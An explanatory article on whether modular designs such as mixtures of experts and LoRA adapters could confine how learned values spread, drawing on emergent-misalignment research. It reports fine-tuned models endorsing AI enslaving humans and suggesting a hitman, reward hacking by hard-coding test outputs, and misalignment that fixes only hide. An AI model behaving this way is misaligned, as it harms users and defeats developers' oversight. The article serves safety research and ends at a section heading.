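# Modular architectures as a way to control how AI values generalize

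## Dense models, experts, adapters and the spread of learned values

In a modular architecture, separate parts of a neural network do separate work, so developers can train, switch off or replace one part without much effect on the rest. Many large language models already use a loosely modular design, the mixture of experts, mainly because it makes them cheaper to run. Modularity interests AI safety researchers because training a language model on one narrow task sometimes changes how it behaves on subjects the training didn't cover, and the change can be for the worse. If such a change were located in one identifiable part of the network, developers might be able to confine it there or remove it.

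Value generalization is the spread of dispositions learned in training to situations the training data did not cover. Here, a model that reliably gives honest answers has learned the value of honesty, whether or not it has an inner life. Developers rely on generalization because no training set covers every request. For example, a model that learns to refuse help with one poison should also refuse help with others. The goal is therefore to control what spreads and how far, rather than to prevent spread.

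Much of the research on modular networks concerns knowledge, such as whether facts about biology or skill at coding are located in particular parts of the network. A method that isolates this knowledge may do nothing about a disposition such as a tendency to deceive, which can affect answers on any subject, whereas facts about viruses matter mostly when someone asks about viruses.

### How a language model learns

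Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token, which is a word or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token by itself. Both parts add their results to the list, so later layers work from a running total of earlier results. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token.

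Parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine how a model processes text. Most of them sit in weight matrices, large grids of numbers that multiply the list of numbers representing each token. In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token.

Training sets the parameters. The model predicts the next token of some text, and a loss function measures how far off it was, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The gradient records how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. A gradient update then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

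θ ← θ − η∇L

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the step size, or learning rate. This rule doesn't restrict an update to the parameters a person would consider relevant. In a dense model, one example of bad code can change parameters that the model also uses for medical questions and small talk.

Pretraining repeats this step over an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues it on a much smaller set of chosen examples, to teach the model a task or a manner of answering. Reinforcement learning works from scores instead of example answers: the model produces several attempts, a grader assigns each a reward, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers often combine these methods. DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese AI company, describes pretraining its DeepSeek-V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens. It then made separate copies for domains such as mathematics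 and coding, gave each copy fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, and trained a single final model to imitate them all. (DeepSeek calls these copies "experts" too, but they are whole models and have nothing to do with the experts described below.)

Training on scores can lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward in a way the developer did not intend. For instance, a model rewarded when its code passes a set of tests might write a program that recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. The program is useless, but because it earns high reward, each update makes the model more likely to repeat the trick.

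### Mixtures of experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward network in a layer with many smaller ones, the experts, and uses only a few of them on each token. A small learned component, the router, makes the choice. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, set out the standard form. For a token with representation x, the router r gives every routed expert a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

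p = softmax(r(x))

The layer keeps the k experts with the largest weights, a set called K, and adds up their outputs:

y = Σ pᵢEᵢ(x) for i in K, plus Σ Sⱼ(x) for every shared expert j

Suppose a layer has four routed experts with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1. Softmax gives them weights of about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If k is 2, the layer runs only the top two experts and multiplies their outputs by 0.64 and 0.24. The shared experts, Sⱼ, run on every token regardless of these scores. *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) explains that shared experts capture features common to all text, so routed experts can learn specialized ones.

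The formula partly separates the experts, because an expert outside K for a given token contributes nothing to that token's output and so receives no gradient from it. But this separation applies to each token individually, and a task contains many tokens. Wang and colleagues point out that tokens within the same input activate different experts, so a standard model uses most or all of its experts over the course of a task. Developers also add a load-balancing term to the loss, which pushes the router to use all experts about equally, regardless of what a token is about or whether the text around it is honest.

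DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model whose parameters anyone can download, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. According to DeepSeek, each of its 61 layers has one shared expert and 384 routed experts, and six of the routed experts, about 1.6%, process each token. Researchers say a model has higher sparsity when it uses a smaller share of its experts. The larger Kimi K3 model, from the Chinese company Moonshot, activates a similar share, 16 of 896 experts (Kimi, 2026).

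DeepSeek departs from the textbook formula by computing the router's scores with a function other than softmax. It also replaces the learned router in the first three layers with a fixed rule that assigns experts based on the token's identity.

The dimensions in DeepSeek's report allow a rough estimate of how many active parameters are shared by all tokens. Feed-forward networks of the type used for its experts usually have three weight matrices. If each expert has three matrices of 7,168 by 3,072, it holds about 66 million parameters, and six routed experts in each of 61 layers come to about 24 billion. The other 25 billion or so active parameters, in the attention parts, the shared experts and elsewhere, process every token regardless of routing. So even in a very sparse model, about half of the parameters used for any token are used for all tokens. A disposition stored in those shared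 parameters would survive the removal of any routed expert.

### Adapters

Adapters start from a finished model. Developers freeze its parameters and train a small set of new ones on top. The commonest kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed at Microsoft. Where the original model multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, the adapted model uses

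W + (α/r)BA

W stays fixed, and training changes only A and B. The rank r sets how thin these two matrices are, and the constant α scales their product. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and r is 32, A maps 4,096 input numbers to 32, and B maps those 32 to 4,096 outputs. The adapter can therefore change this matrix's output only through those 32 numbers.

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of new parameters as the rank times the sum of the input and output dimensions, here 32 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 262,144. Full fine-tuning could change all 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 parameters in the full matrix, which is 64 times as many.

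B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model behaves exactly like the original when training begins. Before deployment, developers can add the scaled product into W, which lets the adapted model run as fast as the original. They can later subtract the product to recover W. Directly fine-tuning a dense model can be undone only if someone has kept a copy of the old parameters.

Adapters and experts differ in how they are activated. *Modular Deep Learning*, a survey by Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues (2023), distinguishes fixed routing from learned routing. Adapters generally use fixed routing, so a developer decides in advance that, for example, the adapter for legal work runs on legal requests. A mixture-of-experts layer learns its routing in training, which, according to the survey, often leaves the parts underused and insufficiently specialized. For control, a part of a network counts as a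 module only if developers can train it, switch it off or remove it with a predictable and limited effect on the rest. Experts do not necessarily meet that standard, and experiments are needed to determine whether they specialize in anything a person would recognize.

An adapter is easy to remove, but research on emergent misalignment shows that its small size is a poor guide to how widely it changes behaviour.

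### The insecure-code experiment

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that gave the phenomenon its name, which the team first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each one, a user asked for ordinary programming help, and the answer was only code with a security flaw and no comment or warning.

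The model learned the task and wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding requests. It also changed in ways unrelated to code. It said that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested a hitman to a user who had had enough of their husband. On a set of eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for the original GPT-4o. Another copy of GPT-4o rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and separately for coherence. The researchers discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted the remaining answers that scored below 30 for alignment as misaligned, according to the article's supplement.

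Two control models did not become misaligned in this way. One received nearly the same training, but on secure code. The other was trained on the same insecure code, but in conversations where the user had openly asked for it, for example for teaching, so the flaws in the code alone cannot explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the training data seem to imply, since an assistant looks malicious if it slips vulnerabilities into a trusting user's program, but not if it fulfils a teacher's request for them.

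*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the 20% figure comes from eight questions the original team picked after the fact because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions that the team had registered in advance, the rate was 6%. A reader commenting on a follow-up study put the rates on the pre-registered questions at 5.7% for the insecure-code model and 5.2% for a model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, which would make them nearly equal. The 20% rate shows how bad the misbehaviour can get on particular questions, but the 6% rate is the better guide to how often such a model misbehaves on questions that weren't selected for their results.

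Later work gives better evidence that the effect exists than that it is universal. Schreiber and Goldstein found it again in GPT-4o using 240 new prompts, but when they repeated the training with a different random seed, only two of 12 open-weight models showed it consistently. In the follow-up study, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues got much stronger results by training on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports instead of code, with up to 40% of answers misaligned. The same reader objected that bad advice is a short step from other bad advice, so this is weaker evidence of broad misalignment than a jump from code would be. That is a fair point, but 90% of the misaligned answers from the model trained on extreme sports were not about sport.

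Turner, Soligo and colleagues also tested whether the adapter's small capacity caused the effect, since a small update might force a model to learn a crude general lesson. Full fine-tuning produced the effect as well, so LoRA is not the cause. They then trained a single rank-1 LoRA adapter on one weight matrix, in one layer of a 48-layer model. This made between 9.5% and 21.5% of answers misaligned, depending on the training data. Even an extremely local change to the network can therefore affect behaviour broadly.

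Betley and colleagues cite later research in which training on examples of reward hacking also led to emergent misalignment. A developer who accidentally rewards a model for cheating on tests may therefore make it misaligned in other ways too.

### What better control would have to show

Three things would have to be true for a modular model to give developers better control over a harmful trait than a dense model does.

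The model must have learned the trait in one part. Some methods try to arrange this in advance. Gradient routing, for example, uses labels on the training data to choose which parameters each example can update. Other methods search for the trait after training. Either way, ablating the part that contains the trait (switching it off or deleting it) should reduce the trait far more than ablating a comparable part elsewhere.

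Removing the part must also remove the trait in new situations, including ones the developer did not think to test, and this is hard to establish. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common fixes can hide emergent misalignment instead of removing it, so that it returns when a prompt resembles the training data. In its GPT-4o tests, placing ordinary questions inside a code template raised the rate of misaligned answers. Betley and colleagues also found that asking for answers as Python code brought out misalignment even in models that had seemed fine on the original questions. A test of removal therefore has to include prompts that resemble the harmful training data as well as prompts that look nothing like it.

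Finally, the remaining model must keep its abilities. Deleting a LoRA adapter restores the original weights, which removes everything the adapter learned, including any useful skills. A company that fine-tuned a model to write better code wants to remove the malice without losing the coding skill. The relevant measure is the model's performance in its deployment configuration, the set of modules left on when people use it.

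Passing all three would show that modular control works, but showing that it works better than the alternative requires a comparison with a matched dense model, and the two are hard to match. Wang and colleagues trained a dense model and a standard mixture of experts on the same 130 billion tokens, with about 1 billion active parameters each. The dense model scored 33.0 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the mixture of experts scored 37.5. Their mixture-of-experts design has 14 billion parameters in total, so models matched on active parameters still differ in overall size as well as ability.

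Differences in size, initial alignment and how well a model has learned its task could be mistaken for an effect of architecture. Schreiber and Goldstein found that emergent misalignment was more common in models with more total parameters. The two open-weight models that showed it consistently are both mixtures of experts, but at 235 billion and 671 billion parameters they are also among the largest in the study, so the data don't show whether architecture or size is responsible. Models that started out better aligned also deteriorated more, and misalignment tended to appear after a model had mostly learned its task. A dense model is a fair comparison if it has similar ability, starts out about as well aligned, and learns the harmful task equally well.

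## Why narrow training changes broad behaviour, and what separation could prevent

Whether a module boundary can contain a harmful trait depends on why the trait spreads, and researchers disagree about that. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) sorts the explanations into three groups. Some researchers think fine-tuning strengthens a malicious persona that the model can already play. Others attribute the spread to the intent implied by the training data, and others to properties of the training process. Each explanation rests on a different mix of models, data and training set-ups, so researchers can't use the existing results to choose between them. The explanations may also overlap, since a model could respond to implied malice by strengthening a malicious persona.

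### Overlapping features

Part of the spread may come from how models pack information into limited space. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its results to this list. A feature is a direction in the space of these lists that represents something, such as Python code or an insulting tone. A list of d numbers has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. Models seem to represent many more features than that, so the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.

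Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, derive what this overlap does during fine-tuning. They write the residual stream h at some layer as a sum of features:

h ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length one, and fᵢ is how strongly the feature is present. Fine-tuning on insecure code pushes h along the insecure-code direction by some amount α:

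Δh ≈ α d_code

The strength of any other feature j is the dot product of its direction with h, so it changes by

Δfⱼ = dⱼ · Δh ≈ α (dⱼ · d_code) = α cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two directions. Strengthening one feature therefore strengthens its neighbours in proportion to their cosine similarity.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a harmful feature has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the insecure-code feature, and training raises the insecure-code feature by 10 units. The harmful feature rises by 3 units, even though no training example contained it. A feature at right angles to the insecure-code feature doesn't change. Whether 3 units would change an answer depends on how later layers use the feature, which the derivation doesn't cover.

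To test the idea, Minegishi and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) into many candidate features. They picked the 100 features that best identified insecure code, secure code and toxic text, and measured how close the code features were to the toxic ones. They also counted misaligned answers to the eight questions from the original insecure-code experiment, and found none from any of the models before fine-tuning.

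| Model | Similarity to toxic features: secure code | Similarity to toxic features: insecure code | Misaligned answers after secure code | Misaligned answers after insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.047 | 0.209 | 56 | 97 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.044 | 0.173 | 16 | 63 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.051 | 0.139 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.045 | 0.303 | 11 | 35 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.076 | 0.168 | 11 | 81 |

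In all five models, insecure-code features were closer to toxic features than secure-code features were. Among the Gemma models, both this similarity and misalignment fell as model size increased. Across model families, though, similarity poorly predicts the amount of misalignment. Llama had the highest similarity but only 35 misaligned answers, while gpt-oss, a mixture of experts, had the second-lowest similarity but 81 misaligned answers. After training on secure code, the smallest Gemma model gave 56 misaligned answers and the largest gave none, even though the smallest model's secure-code features were no closer to toxic ones.

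The toxic features are also a rough proxy for malice, because the words they promote most are largely swearwords and insults, and a model can recommend enslaving humanity in polite language.

The team then removed the half of a mixed training set that lay closest to the toxic features. Misaligned answers from Gemma-2 2B fell from 87 to 57, but only to 84 when they removed a random half. Removing examples that another language model picked out as dangerous worked almost as well, leaving 59 misaligned answers. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is mainly correlational, since they didn't move features closer together or further apart to see whether misalignment changed. Superposition plausibly explains some of the spread, but these results don't establish how much.

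### Why training finds the general lesson

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or to give bad advice in general. Both would fit the training data, so fit alone doesn't explain why training so often produces the general behaviour.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the two solutions in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026). According to a summary in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), the general solution was much easier to reach, on measures of efficiency and stability. That would explain why bad advice spreads from medicine to other subjects, even without any special link between them. If all the training questions are medical, the loss doesn't penalize bad advice about money, so training will tend to settle on whichever solution is easier.

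Changing the pace of training doesn't seem to help. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* also reports a search across 29 schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate, using one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and one set of risky financial advice. The researchers looked for a run that learned the financial task at least as well as another run but stayed better aligned elsewhere. On 320 questions about harmful subjects, the largest alignment advantage was about 2 points out of 100. On only 24 questions it was 16 or 17 points, but it shrank steadily as they added questions, so most of it was probably noise. The search varied only the schedule, so it doesn't show that narrow solutions are impossible to find. A modular design would change which parameters training can use, which might make the general solution harder to learn.

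Misalignment also spreads unevenly across prompts, and some of this unevenness can be predicted before the harmful training starts. Zhang and colleagues recorded the original model's activations for each test prompt and measured them along 150 random directions. They then fitted a simple linear model to predict from those measurements how aligned the answer to each prompt would be after fine-tuning. The linear model predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation across prompts. Activations from the pretrained model, before any safety training, worked as well as those from the finished assistant.

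One reason may be that fine-tuning shifts the activations for similar prompts in similar ways. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the activations for each test prompt overlapped with those for the training prompts before fine-tuning. In a middle layer, this overlap explained about 84% of the variation in how closely the test prompt's shift after fine-tuning resembled those of the training prompts, while overlap with random directions explained about 3%. In the last layer, overlap with the training prompts explained only 26%, and all of these tests used two closely related Qwen models. Still, if changes spread between similar prompts, a router that sends dissimilar prompts to different experts might limit some of that spread.

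### Evidence for a shared disposition

Other experiments suggest that the trait is located in parts of the network that are used for every topic. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for a persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. The model processed the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, any difference in the activations came from the description. Nadaf did this for four unrelated subjects, including code, and for each one extracted the few directions in which the activations differed most. The four sets of directions overlapped 657 times as much as random directions would.

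Nadaf then fine-tuned the model while removing these directions from the residual stream at every step. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. These interventions are stronger evidence of a cause than a similarity score, although they come from a single model. Removing the directions during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour.

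Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, had more success in separating the two. They estimated how much each weight contributed to the answers of a model fine-tuned on harmful advice. They then set the most important of these weights to zero in the original model, except those needed for ordinary tasks, before fine-tuning it. The model still learned to give the narrow bad advice but gave fewer misaligned answers on other subjects. Removing weights chosen using one kind of bad advice often reduced the spread from another kind too.

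This is encouraging for modular control, because it suggests that a model can learn a narrow behaviour with less change to its broader behaviour. But the weights are scattered across both the attention and feed-forward parts of the network, and nothing in the architecture groups them.

Attention may be particularly important in how narrow training changes broad behaviour. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one each on bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. They ranked 368 attention heads, the parallel units that make up each layer's attention part, by how far each pushed the residual stream towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Replacing the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model reduced misaligned answers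 from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports.

Those rates come from only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, so their exact values are uncertain. Replacing randomly chosen heads in the same layers had much less effect. If a mixture of experts stored the trait in its attention heads too, the trait would be outside the experts. But Nadaf, Orgad and colleagues, and Haseeb and Tahir examined dense models, and a mixture of experts might store the trait elsewhere.

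### What an unused expert does not learn

Sparse routing does give one exact guarantee: an expert that processes none of the training tokens receives no gradient from them. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation*, prove this as a gradient isolation lemma. For token t, they write the output of a mixture-of-experts layer as

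h′ₜ = U(hₜ) + Σ gₜᵢEᵢ(hₜ; θᵢ)

U is everything in the layer that runs on all tokens. Eᵢ is expert i, with parameters θᵢ, and gₜᵢ is its gate value for token t, which is zero when the router doesn't send the token to that expert.

The parameters θᵢ appear nowhere else in the model, so they can affect the loss L only through the term gₜᵢEᵢ. By the chain rule, their gradient is

∇L(θᵢ) = Σₜ gₜᵢ (∂Eᵢ/∂θᵢ)ᵀ ∂L/∂h′ₜ

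with the sum running over all training tokens. If gₜᵢ is zero for every token, every term in the sum is zero, and so is the gradient. The same conclusion follows without calculus. If an expert never runs, changing its parameters cannot change the loss, and a loss that doesn't change has a slope of zero.

An expert receives no gradient during narrow training only if the router never picks it. Even three tokens out of a million would produce a gradient. In a standard model, few experts would go unused unless developers arranged it, since a single task uses most of them. Many optimizers also apply weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at every step even when their gradient is zero, so developers may have to freeze an unused expert to keep it exactly as it was.

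Zheng and colleagues also ask when training in one language leaves another untouched. Suppose developers train only a chosen set of experts and freeze everything else, including the router. If text in the second language never uses the chosen experts, the model's output on that text stays exactly the same. The proof goes layer by layer. The first layer receives the same input as before, so the router picks the same experts, none of which has changed. The next layer therefore receives the same input, and the same holds for every later layer.

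When the languages share some experts, Zheng and colleagues bound the average change in output:

average change ≤ C Σ pᵢLᵢ‖Δθᵢ‖

The sum covers the trained experts. For each one, pᵢ is how often text in the second language uses it, Lᵢ is how sensitive its output is to its parameters, and ‖Δθᵢ‖ is how far training moved them. The constant C reflects how strongly the rest of the network can amplify a change. If the second language used the trained experts 20% of the time instead of 2%, the bound would be ten times as high. The bound assumes that the update doesn't alter the routing. Zheng and colleagues say it explains a trend rather than giving a worst-case guarantee.

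Their own experiment shows how much overlap can remain. They selected and trained 128 experts for Bengali in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and then deleted them. On a reading comprehension test, the Bengali score fell from 54.2 to 1.0, and the English score barely changed. But Telugu fell from 60.4 to 7.8 and Korean from 47.8 to 12.5, so other languages also relied heavily on those experts. Separating values may well be harder than separating a language, because a router can usually recognize Bengali from the tokens themselves but can rarely determine from a single token whether an answer is honest.

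### What still changes around it

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't freeze the rest of the model. Attention, the shared experts and the embeddings (the table that turns each token into its first list of numbers) can receive gradient from every training token, and the router can change too.

An expert whose parameters haven't changed can therefore still behave differently. Suppose changes in the shared parts turn its usual input h into h + Δh. Leaving aside the layer's other components, the output is then

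h + Δh + gᵢEᵢ(h + Δh; θᵢ)

The expert receives a different input, so its output will generally change. Even if it didn't, the Δh outside the expert would pass straight to the next layer. In the invented example above, the 3 extra units of the harmful feature would reach later layers whatever the expert did. The router also takes the altered residual stream as input, so it may choose different experts.

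Separate experts still read from and write to the same residual stream, where the directions for insecure code and malice can overlap. Separating the experts can limit when that overlap does harm. If developers freeze all the shared parts and train one expert on insecure code, that expert can add its changes only to the tokens it processes, so a conversation that never activates it would proceed as before.

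But conversations can mix subjects. If a user pastes some code and then asks about their marriage, the trained expert may process the code, and attention can carry its output forward to the tokens of the answer. A test with only ordinary questions would miss this.

### Two predictions about separating by topic

Suppose a model has one module for medicine and another for finance, and developers fine-tune it on bad medical advice. If the model stores the harmful trait with its medical knowledge, the damage should stay in the medical module, so the financial advice should remain sound and switching off the medical module should remove the problem. If training instead strengthens a general disposition in the model's shared parts, the financial advice should get worse too, and switching off the medical module won't fix it.

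The most direct evidence on topics favours the second prediction. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). They fine-tuned models on harmful answers from one combination at a time and tested them on all twelve. Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same subject, and changing the subject made relatively little difference. For example, a model trained on harmful tutoring in one subject was much more misaligned when tutoring in other subjects than a model trained on harmful critiques.

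Askin and colleagues found the same pattern in an artificial language, where they could vary the similarity of subjects and tasks independently. A boundary between medicine and finance therefore wouldn't stop most of the spread. A boundary between giving advice and summarizing might stop more, though some misalignment also spread between tasks.

Other results suggest that the misbehaviour still depends partly on context. *Conditional misalignment* treats misbehaviour that returns in contexts resembling the training data as a separate component of emergent misalignment. A topic module might contain that component if its router recognized those contexts.

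Training data that contain nothing harmful can also cause misalignment if a model applies what it learned in the wrong context. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) trained models on behaviour that was appropriate in one context and tested them in another where it wasn't. Misalignment on questions about gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4%, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1%. Separation by context looks more promising here, because developers want to keep the behaviour in the context where they taught it and only stop it from spreading to others.

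Most of the evidence suggests that emergent misalignment from harmful advice reflects a general disposition, so separation by topic alone will probably not contain it. Developers would need a module that collects what the model learns from harmful examples, whatever their subject. A router trained only to lower the loss and spread the work evenly may never produce such a module.

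## Whether experts specialize without being told to

Confining a value to one part of a network would be easier if ordinary training already produced suitable parts. Most research on whether it does covers subjects and skills, so it gives only indirect evidence about values.

### Earlier work on dense networks

Researchers first looked for natural modules in dense networks. In 2021 Daniel Filan and colleagues treated a network as a graph, with neurons as points and weights as the strength of the links between them. They measured how well the graph divided into groups with strong links within them and weak links between them. Trained networks usually divided more cleanly than untrained ones, and often more cleanly than random networks with the same distribution of weights. But this method only measures how neurons are connected, and a tightly linked group may not perform any function that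 a person would recognize.

Around the same time, Róbert Csordás and colleagues tested directly whether a network reuses the same part whenever it needs the same function. They froze a trained network and learned a mask that kept only the weights needed for one function. Reuse would make the masks overlap across contexts. They found little reuse. Networks tended instead to learn the same operation separately for each context. A value stored this way would be hard to remove, since deleting one copy would leave the others. Nadaf's results on emergent misalignment suggest that harmful dispositions are not stored separately, since the persona directions for four unrelated subjects overlapped heavily.

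The search for modules in dense networks still hasn't settled the matter. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) attributes the difficulty partly to nobody knowing what form the modules should take. Mixtures of experts make the question easier to study because the boundaries between modules already exist, so researchers only have to find out whether the experts do different jobs.

### How load balancing can prevent specialization

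Without intervention, a router tends to favour a few experts. Those experts receive more updates and soon dominate the layer, while the others go to waste. Uneven use also slows the hardware, because developers usually spread the experts over many chips and the busiest chip holds up the rest. Developers use the load-balancing loss to prevent both problems, and Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, write it as

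LBL = N Σ fᵢPᵢ

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average weight the router gives that expert. Suppose a layer has four experts and sends each token to one of them. If each expert gets a quarter of the tokens and an average weight of 0.25, the loss is 4 × (4 × 0.25 × 0.25) = 1. If one expert gets every token with a weight close to 1, the loss is about 4.

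How much the load-balancing loss interferes with specialization depends on which tokens developers count when computing it. Large training runs split each batch of text among many chips. Most open-source training software computed the loss separately for each chip's portion, called a micro-batch, which may hold only a few documents. If all of them are computer code, the loss penalizes the router for sending code to a coding expert. Every expert then has to process some code, even if dividing the text by subject would balance the load across the whole batch.

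Qiu and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Alibaba, changed this by adding up the counts across chips before computing the loss. With micro-batch balancing, no expert received more than 15% of the code or mathematics tokens, whereas with balancing over the whole batch, many experts each received more than 20% of the mathematics tokens. The models also improved, and a 15-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from 48.1 to 54.3. Performance was nearly as good when the team computed the loss on a random sample from the whole batch that was no larger than a micro-batch, so the variety of the text matters more than the amount.

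The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a similar result for two 16-billion-parameter models. The model balanced without an extra loss term didn't have to spread each document evenly across its experts, and those experts were more specialized.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, offer a mathematical reason. They write a token's representation as h = μ + ξ, where μ is common to all the tokens under consideration and ξ is what distinguishes this one. The router multiplies h by a matrix P to get its scores:

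Ph = Pμ + Pξ

The term Pμ, the part of the router's scores that comes from what all tokens have in common, pushes every token towards the same experts, which the load-balancing loss penalizes. Training can lower the loss by making Pμ equal for all experts, since adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which are highest. What the tokens have in common then no longer affects which experts the router picks. The proof uses a simplified loss, but the researchers saw signs of this effect in gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a load-balancing loss, and not in two models that balance their experts by other means.

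This could matter for values, because a disposition may be something that tokens have in common. If a hostile tone runs through a whole document, balancing within that document would train the router to disregard the tone. Balancing over a varied batch should weaken the effect, since some documents would be hostile and others friendly. This is an extrapolation, as Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick didn't study tone or values.

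Specialization can also change after pretraining. In *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026) continued training two mixture-of-experts models on 60% Hebrew and 40% English data. Routing shifted away from experts that favoured one language and towards experts used for both. So developers who identify an expert's role need to check it again after any substantial training.

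### Subjects or tokens

Researchers have disagreed about whether experts specialize in subjects, such as biology, or in kinds of token, such as punctuation. The early evidence favoured tokens. In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) introduced a model with eight experts per layer, two of them active for each token. They ran it on parts of the Pile, a large collection of text sorted by source, and counted how often the router chose each expert. The counts were very similar for physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers, and differed slightly only for a set of synthetic mathematics problems.

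The router did respond to the form of the text. It always sent the indentation in code to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers. In a middle layer, neighbouring tokens had the same first-choice expert about 24% to 28% of the time, compared with the 12.5% expected by chance.

Developers of some later models, including OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3, did find that text on different subjects went to different experts. Mixtral may therefore have been unusual. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that Mixtral's developers built its experts from copies of a dense network, so the experts would have started out alike. Qiu and colleagues attribute the general lack of subject specialization in earlier models to micro-batch balancing.

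But a newer model gives much the same result as Mixtral. Lasy and colleagues repeated the test with gpt-oss-20b on about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile. For each expert and each part, they calculated

preference = p(part | expert) / p(part)

An expert's score on a part of the data is the share of the expert's tokens that come from that part, divided by the part's share of all tokens. A biology specialist would score far above 1 on biology and near 0 on most other subjects. A few experts scored well above 1 on code or scientific papers, but most scores were close to 1.

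One reason may be that some experts are used for nearly every subject. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) calls these a "standing committee" and looks for them among the experts that rank near the top of their layer in more than 80% of subjects. According to Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, this and related studies all find that a small group of experts receives most of the routing weight in every subject, while peripheral experts respond more to particular subjects. If a disposition affects answers on every subject, the committee would be a natural place to look for it, but deleting those experts would probably damage everything else the model does.

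Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick argue that both sides of the dispute describe effects of the same mechanism. Because the router is a single matrix multiplication, the difference between two tokens' scores has a limit:

‖Phᵢ − Phⱼ‖ ≤ ‖P‖ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖

Here ‖P‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any difference. Tokens with similar representations must therefore get similar scores, and usually the same experts. In early layers a representation mostly reflects the token itself, so experts look like token specialists. In later layers it also reflects the context. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" activated many of the same experts in everyday text as in code, but the overlap was smaller in later layers.

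Very different tokens can also share experts, so routing is a poor guide to content. The researchers took solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems, written by 60 models, and recorded which experts processed them in three mixture-of-experts models. Solutions to the same problem by two different models shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, no more than solutions to different problems by the same model. Routing therefore depended on which model wrote the solution as well as on the problem. This is mildly encouraging for separating values, which often show in how a model answers, but the differences between models could also be merely stylistic.

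Routing on a prompt can also fail to predict routing on the answer. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated almost the same experts. The routing diverged once the model began answering the question. Removing 20 of the 32 experts from each of the last two layers raised the loss on prompts by less than 10%, but raised the loss on answers substantially. A developer looking for an expert involved in deception would therefore have to study the model while it was answering.

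### Experts as small tasks

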